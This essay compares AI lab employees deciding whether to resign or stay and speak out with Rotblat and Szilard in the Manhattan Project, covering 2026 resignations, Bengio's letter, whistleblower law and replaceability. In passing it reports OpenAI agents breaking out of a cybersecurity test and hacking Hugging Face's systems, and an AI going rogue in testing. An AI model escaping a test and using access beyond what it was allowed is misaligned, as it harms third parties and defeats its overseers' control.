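Szilard has also become an example of how races start. Michael Posner's essay *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (August 2026) opens with the 1939 letter in which Szilard and Einstein urged Roosevelt to get ahead of Germany. Posner, who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University, compares AI developers who warn about their own work to the Manhattan Project scientists, who in his view saw the danger but felt powerless to set limits.

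In November the law professor Roberto Tallarita listed Szilard among the scientists who kept building the bomb although they knew what it could do. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) looked for their reasons in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and found several that AI developers also give. Some thought the discovery was inevitable, and some thought the enemy would make it first. Others understood the danger in theory but could not believe it would happen. Tallarita admits that he is like them, having worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) since 2015 without meaningfully changing his life. He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, people will almost certainly build it.

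The most recent essay, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (4 December 2026), draws a more hopeful lesson. According to its summary, the Manhattan Project shows that scientists have considerable influence, and therefore a moral and political responsibility. This is nearly the opposite of Posner's description, and the history partly supports both. Szilard helped start the project but could not stop the bombing of Hiroshima. Scientists seem to have had more influence when offering governments a weapon than when asking them not to use it.

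### Speaking out while employed

People who worry about AI risk were debating jobs at the labs well before 2026. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, updated its guidance in May 2024 because events of the previous year had made it more concerned about these companies. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, it still answered that "it's complicated" and that the choice depends on the role, the company and the person.

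Bagiński and Buteau (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, discussed what people should say once they have taken such a job. The proposal appeared in September 2025 on the forum LessWrong, where Samuel Buteau writes as Ishual. He and Mateusz Bagiński observed that many people join labs to make AI safer even though they believe the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control. These people would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). Bagiński and Buteau argued that they should say so publicly, and add that a saner world would agree not to build such dangerous systems until it knew how to do so safely.

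Under the proposal, a researcher who wants to keep some influence at work could avoid calling the present situation insane. Or they could say openly that they will cooperate with a halt if enough others do, and will otherwise try to win.

Szilard did something similar in 1945, when he kept his job, asked his colleagues to go on record and softened his wording to win more signatures. But his petition had to go through the Army, which kept it from Truman. An AI lab employee can publish a statement online, though they may lose goodwill at work.

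Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that a few such statements would change little. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, was already giving similar warnings, while other experts disagreed. Nanda would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, joined in. He also thought a ban was politically infeasible. A statement from him would achieve nothing unless people noticed it, and then it could annoy the colleagues he was trying to influence.

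Nate Soares, who had co-written a book arguing for a global halt, replied that policymakers often hear from labs that AI is risky, but don't hear lab employees asking the world to stop everyone, including their own employer. He said elected officials had remarked on this. He accepted that 50 people might be too many to hope for at that point, but thought even 12 respected people inside one lab could make the view acceptable there, which might eventually allow the head of the lab to say it too.

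Nanda had some sympathy with the aim of changing a lab's culture, but preferred to use internal memos and open argument on company channels. Soares agreed that this could work better for researchers without a public profile. They still disagreed about what researchers should do if their lab lets them give interviews only if they never say the world should stop. Nanda regarded this condition as normal caution for a large company. Soares thought the researcher should probably leave and give the restriction as the reason.

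Both men were guessing about numbers. A secret ballot like the one Farrington Daniels held in Chicago would be better evidence of what lab staff believe, if its questions were clearer than his.

### The departures of 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year because he wanted a more cautious employer, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). At both companies he had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. This is capabilities research, so Coxon was giving up work that he thought increased the danger, whereas a safety researcher who resigns gives up work meant to reduce it.

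*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's statement. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that can improve itself. He wrote that the people building it sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff express more fear in private than in the press. He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood what is at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they must build it first.

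Coxon rejected this reasoning. He argued that companies would be justified in rushing to make superintelligence safe during a race only if they were extraordinarily confident that there was no better option, and he thought there might be one. Weeks earlier, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Coxon believed that such incidents had made it more realistic for American labs to agree to slow down. He thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

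Coxon left, as Rotblat did, but his request to the people who remained was closer to Szilard's. He did not ask other researchers to resign, but asked whether they would keep working without objecting because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

Coxon's departure was also far more public than Rotblat's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning, which had not happened after earlier resignations from AI labs. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. But the heads of frontier labs were calling for a slowdown at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the attention was due to Coxon.

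About two weeks before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) agreed with Coxon about the danger and explained why he wanted to work on it from outside. He doubted that governments would find the will to restrain the companies while only the companies could see what they were building. A lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton therefore wants labs to disclose their progress, report near-misses and submit to independent checks, and he hopes to show at METR that such checks are possible.

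David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, gave his reasons for quitting in an essay in The Atlantic in early October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the essay. Robinson argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this no longer works as AI grows more capable. His example was the company's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. He called his former colleagues smart and well-meaning, but thought that a company rushing from one launch to the next could not take enough care.

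Robinson's nuclear comparison was with power plants, where engineers plan slowly and add layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. The lesson, unlike Rotblat's, is that people will go on running the dangerous technology and should run it properly.

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this was about safeguards, but Robinson had also complained about pace. However, that same week OpenAI cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests.

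### Bengio's appeal to lab staff

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, went further than Coxon and asked people to leave the labs. His letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. It appeared on 8 October in Transformer, a publication about AI.

He began by admitting that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. When ChatGPT came out, he realised that systems nobody knew how to control were much closer than he had assumed. He said he was not judging people who stayed, and conceded that they had far more information and resources than the public. But he asked them to think honestly about whether they wanted to take part in something that might be pushing humanity towards disaster.

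Bengio then argued that safety work at the companies does not slow the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He did not expect the heads of the labs to fix this. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just given speeches much like his own at the UN Security Council, but he thought they had not acted as if they believed what they were saying. He acknowledged that shareholders, profit and competition constrain them.

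Bengio then rejected two versions of the argument that AI development is a race. One holds that the United States has to build self-improving AI before China does, and the other that each American company has to build it before its rivals because only that company would use it morally. He argued that neither country and none of the companies is ready to build it safely. He also did not expect enough regulation in time, which left the choice to the employees.

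Finally, he offered them another place to work. In 2025 he had founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that will not scheme and will respect safety instructions. Rotblat had no comparable organization to join in 1944. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, and it needed staff.

Bengio's own historical example was the American offer in 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed because neither side would leave the race first. This example supports his fear of races more than his advice. A researcher could agree that safety teams have not slowed the labs enough and still think the labs would be more dangerous without them. Whether to leave then depends on how much good the researcher could do elsewhere. Bengio knows the outside options well, but he is also recruiting for one of them.

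### The case for staying

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research on making AI systems act as people intend. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that he personally puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judges current models to be low-risk. Benton, whom Hubinger managed, insists that Hubinger means the estimate and has worked on the problem for almost ten years.

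The two judgements are consistent if the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. On that view, the time to do safety research is now, and a lab gives researchers access to the models that lead up to the dangerous ones. In 2025, Soares cited Hubinger as evidence that an Anthropic researcher could say publicly that the world should stop and still keep the job. Hubinger is probably the closest to Szilard of the people in this debate.

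Another Anthropic employee, who works on capabilities, took a similar position in the discussion of *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. This person was about 70% confident that a global moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement, and regularly said so at work with few social consequences. They stayed because they thought it was good for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, though they considered any resulting acceleration of AI a downside. They would probably quit if many people at other labs felt the same way, but they did not believe many did. The public statements Bagiński and Buteau want could change that belief, so their proposal might lead to resignations even though they do not ask for any.

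Some people stay because they think the danger is much smaller. One person working on capabilities at OpenAI took the risk of superintelligence seriously but thought the odds of it killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were "tiny", because they expected people to notice the danger and respond. This person felt good about speeding up a technology that helps people. They opposed a general pause because it would delay the benefits, but would support banning dangerous forms of superintelligence in advance.

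Nanda makes a fuller case for safety work inside a lab. He thinks people who are very worried about extinction should join one only if they expect this to reduce the risk overall, and he believes his own job does, partly through his research and partly through his influence within the lab. He argues that outsiders mistake a lab for a single decision-maker. The press office that restricts interviews has little to do with the engineers who might adopt a safer training method, or with the executives who will make decisions in an emergency. Someone who works there can find out which of these people will listen.

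*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, adds that insiders learn how companies design and release frontier systems, including the internal politics. This could help them predict what the labs will do and choose more useful research.

Outsiders can't easily check how much influence researchers have inside a lab, because a researcher who talks an executive out of a bad decision can rarely say so publicly. Nanda worried that public criticism would lead senior figures to see safety researchers as troublemakers. One reader took this as evidence against his case, since people who lose their standing by speaking honestly may not have had much influence to begin with. A former OpenAI researcher said that trying to influence institutions from inside tends to achieve little in the long run, and recalled being afraid to anger people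 at the company even when roughly indifferent about leaving.

A year before Bengio's letter, Soares and Nanda also discussed what would happen if every alignment researcher resigned at once. Soares thought that policymakers would take notice, because the companies use this research to justify building such risky systems. Nanda replied that the companies could easily present other work as alignment. Much of ordinary training already consists of getting models to do what people want, he said, and most of the staff who do it would not quit. He granted that a mass resignation could have an impact if the researchers also spoke out, but was unsure how much it would achieve in the political climate of the time.

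## Where the comparison with AI labs holds and where it fails

### The reason for joining

Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb no longer held once he learned that Germany would not build one. Some people at AI labs also have a reason that could stop holding. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 mainly because they thought its leaders neglected safety, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic says it wants to create a "race to the top" by proving that a careful lab can succeed commercially, and so get its competitors to compete on safety. Someone who works there for this reason should leave if it no longer holds, as Rotblat did.

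Rotblat was worried about one rival, Germany, so the news that it had abandoned its bomb project was enough to remove his reason for staying. AI labs have several rivals. If OpenAI gave up, an Anthropic employee could still cite competition from Google as a reason to stay. Comparable news would have to cover all the serious rivals at once, and would most likely be an agreement to stop that outsiders could verify. Coxon thinks American labs might at least agree to slow down.

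A researcher is more likely to discover something about their own employer. The "race to the top" depends on the lab being more careful than its rivals and on the rivals copying it, and evidence could count against either. Steven Adler used to work on safety at OpenAI and is a co-founder of Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that draws up safety benchmarks for the industry. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If they are right, the reason for joining Anthropic no longer holds. But Adler was reporting opinions, whereas Chadwick gave Rotblat intelligence about a fact. Lab staff will probably have to judge from evidence that builds up slowly. Rotblat kept working for most of 1944 despite having that kind of evidence.

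### What the work does

Rotblat's measurements helped people design a bomb, so he stopped contributing to the danger when he left. His case therefore fits a capabilities researcher like Coxon much better than it fits a safety researcher.

However, safety work can also speed up development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. It helps models do what people want, which also makes them better products, and some critics think it sped up the race considerably. One OpenAI researcher wrote on LessWrong that they had pledged not to work on improving RLHF and studied only how it goes wrong, for example when a model learns to score well without doing what the raters wanted. Another participant thought such pledges were a mistake, because future safety techniques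 would also make models more capable, and people who refused to contribute to capabilities would have little say in how safe AI turns out to be.

How much a safety researcher resembles Rotblat therefore depends on the project. Training a model to follow instructions improves something the lab sells, while testing whether the model deceives its operators mostly doesn't, although a good result may help the lab release the model sooner.

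### What there is to decide

Szilard had only weeks to influence one government's decision about a weapon that was nearly ready. AI companies release one model after another, so staff who lose an argument over one launch can try again at the next. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in October shows that a lab can still stop at that stage. But having another chance also makes it easier to put off objecting.

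Szilard's position is closest to that of lab staff who object to how governments use their work. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind's London office, which has 1,200 employees, will soon vote on a union. The organisers want the right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds, and much of their support comes from anger over the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. The scientists who signed Szilard's petition could only appeal to the president. A union agreement could let employees refuse to work on one project and keep their jobs, an option that neither Szilard nor Rotblat had.

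The right to refuse military projects would not help a researcher who thinks the next general-purpose model is itself the danger. Waiting as long as Szilard did would not work either. He could petition at the last moment because an atomic bomb would not destroy a city until someone dropped it, but an AI system might do harm before anyone decides to release it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the OpenAI system that reached Hugging Face's computers had broken out of a cybersecurity test. A researcher who worries about this kind of failure has to object before the lab trains or tests the system.

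### Freedom to speak

The freedom to speak publicly is probably the biggest difference between 1944 and now, although contracts and the fear of dismissal limit it. De Silva made Rotblat keep his reasons for leaving secret, while Coxon published his. Staff who stay can speak too, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

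When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in which they complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

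In November 2026, DeepMind staff in London were protesting a similar clause, which many had signed as a condition of employment. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, quotes one employee who thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" even if Google could not enforce it. Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had changed the contracts of new hires (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026), but the older contracts remained in dispute.

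OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn, two days after its president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with outside evaluators. The company said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers denied going beyond their jobs, and one said he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Koch (2026) takes their side in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Either way, other employees may well become more cautious.

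California has given some lab employees legal protection since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer of frontier models may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a serious danger, or use a contract to prevent the report. The main terms are:

| | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
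| Whom they may tell | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| What they may report | A breach of the act's safety and transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" |
| Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
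| Type of incident | A model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control |
| In court | If a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who made the report.

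LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even when the danger is imminent. The law also leaves out contractors, who often test models for labs. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue. Any employee can report a breach of the law, but only covered employees have explicit protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects companies to exploit the vague definitions in long and expensive lawsuits.

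The law would have done little for most of the people in this debate. Coxon was probably outside it both because he worked on pretraining and because he addressed the public. DeepMind's London staff would need employment contracts under California law to be covered. The three researchers OpenAI fired were probably covered employees, but the law does not include outside evaluators among the people they may tell. Szilard would have had trouble too, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which is how Truman's officials would have described the bombing. A bill before Congress in August 2026 would protect reports of any substantial and specific danger to the public, with no minimum number of deaths.

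### Other jobs and company shares

Rotblat went back to his university in Liverpool. The control of atomic weapons was a secret subject in 1944, so he could not have worked on it outside the Manhattan Project. An AI safety researcher can move to METR, LawZero or Guidelight and work on much the same problem, though perhaps with less access to the newest models. They can also join a lab they trust more, as Coxon did when he moved to Anthropic, or start one. Anthropic's founders did the latter, which added another competitor to the AI race.

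Rotblat thought that some of his colleagues stayed because they feared for their careers. AI lab employees can have far more to lose. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) puts the employees' combined holding at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. If that total includes the seven founders, who hold about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million, which is still enough to affect someone's judgement.

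Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Until then they have a reason to avoid trouble with the company. Afterwards some will be rich enough to leave and pay for safety work elsewhere, and Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with more stock. If many people resign next spring, it will be hard to tell how many are leaving out of conscience rather than because they no longer need a job.

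### Replaceability

Commenters on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a LessWrong post that urged lab staff to quit, discussed replaceability, meaning whether someone who quits would be replaced by a person who does the same work. One commenter thought AI was more likely than not to kill everyone, yet advised people to stay. They expected a replacement to be almost as good at capabilities research and to care far less about the danger. They argued that it would be better to be in the lab when many employees pressed for a pause. The reply was that researchers should strike immediately, because firing such expensive people would look bad and the press would cover it.

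In another discussion, someone guessed that if only the researchers worried about risk quit, AI development might slow by 1% while the field's awareness of risk fell by 10%. Their opponent replied that this left out what those researchers could do from outside, and thought Kokotajlo had done more good by leaving than he could have by staying.

The case for resigning is weaker for a capabilities researcher who is easy to replace, because their departure barely slows the lab down. But being easy to replace strengthens the case for a safety researcher, because little safety work is lost when they leave.

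An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a safety researcher's work at a lab reduces danger by 10 points a year. If she left, her replacement would achieve 4, so 6 points would be lost. Her departure would slow the lab slightly, reducing danger by 0.5 points, and her public statement would reduce it by 1. She would achieve 7 in an outside job, but the next-best applicant would have achieved 4, so her move adds only 3. The second column changes only what her replacement at the lab achieves, from 4 to 7.

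| Effect of leaving, in points a year | Weak replacement | Strong replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work lost inside the lab | −6 | −3 |
| Delay to the lab | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Public statement | +1 | +1 |
| Work elsewhere | +3 | +3 |
| Total | −1.5 | +1.5 |

She should stay in the first case and leave in the second. The dividing line is 5.5, and she should leave if the replacement achieves more than that. She should also leave if nobody else would have filled the outside job, because her work there then adds the full 7 points and the total is +2.5 even with a weak replacement. This could matter for Bengio's appeal, since LawZero was short of staff.

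A capabilities researcher who leaves gives up no safety work. With the same figures for delay, statement and outside work, leaving is worth 4.5 points, nearly half of what a full-time safety researcher achieves in this example. They should stay only if having a worried person inside the lab is worth more than that. The commenter who advised people to stay was therefore relying heavily on staff eventually pressing for a pause.

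Rotblat's resignation probably achieved very little during the war. He was one physicist in a large laboratory and made no public statement, and the laboratory tested a bomb seven months after he left.

### What two famous men can tell us

The United States bombed Hiroshima even though Rotblat had left the project and Szilard had stayed and petitioned against using the bomb, so their cases cannot show whether leaving or staying works better. They also don't show that both are useless, since Rotblat and Szilard were each one man acting largely without the public's knowledge. Nobody knows what would have happened if 50 physicists had resigned from Los Alamos and said why.

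Rotblat's and Szilard's fame makes them worse evidence of what usually follows from resignation or dissent. Rotblat became a public figure largely through Pugwash and the Nobel Prize. If he had resigned and then spent forty years treating thyroid disease, few people would cite him now. Szilard would be famous for the chain reaction and Einstein's letter even if he had never written a petition. Judging resignation by Rotblat leaves out the people who resigned and stayed obscure, just as judging dropping out of university by the billionaires who did it leaves out most dropouts.

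Their later careers don't show a clear difference between the two choices either. Both men took part in the Pugwash conferences, and John Simpson, who signed the petition and stayed, was lobbying Congress within months of the war's end.

Better evidence would come from following everyone who left or stayed at the AI labs, including people who never became known, and recording what changed at the companies afterwards. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement is a small piece of such evidence, because the steps are public and close together. He refused, the press reported it, and OpenAI backed down. But it is far easier to get a company to drop a contract term than to slow its AI development.

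### Deciding in advance when to leave

Lizka Vaintrob, writing about Rotblat for an effective altruism audience, turned his story into a written exercise. Ideally before starting a major project, she would write down her reasons for doing it and the situations in which she would want herself to leave. She divides these situations into red lines, which would definitely make her leave, and red flags, which would make her seriously consider it. She would then show her notes to someone she trusts. Her own notes included learning something that changed her view of her leaders' integrity and seeing important sources of criticism closed off.

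Vaintrob also looked for conditions at Los Alamos that made doubts easier to ignore. The work was secret and urgent, the scientists had a common enemy, and they admired their leaders. She thinks avoiding every workplace with these conditions would be impractical, but she would treat them as a reason to talk to people outside the organization.

Suppose a safety researcher is about to join a frontier AI lab to build tests for deceptive models. She might write that she is joining because she expects the results to affect which models the lab releases. Her red line could be a release despite a failed test, and her red flag could be managers overruling her team without giving a reason at two launches in a row. She could ask a friend outside the industry to review the list with her every six months. Before she has any shares, she could also decide how much money would make her distrust her own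 judgement. She should read the non-disparagement clause before signing, because it may determine whether she can explain a resignation.

It is less clear that the exercise would have shortened Rotblat's delay between Groves's remark in March 1944 and his departure that December. He had already done half of it in 1939, when he worked out his reason and took it to Wertenstein, but he had not set a condition for leaving. If he had written one that autumn, with Poland overrun, he would probably have chosen to stay until he was certain that Germany had no bomb, which is roughly what he did. A condition about the bomb's purpose might have led him to leave in March 1944, but he had little reason in 1939 to imagine an American general talking about the Soviets.

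Setting fixed dates to check his reason for staying might have helped Rotblat more. He learned only in October 1944, from Chadwick, what British scientists may have known since the summer of 1943. If he had asked Chadwick every three months, he might have left by the summer of 1944.

The exercise would probably have helped Robert Wilson more, since he could not explain afterwards why he had kept working when Germany surrendered. The surrender was a public event with a definite date, so if he had written it down beforehand as a reason to leave, he would at least have had to decide whether to stay.
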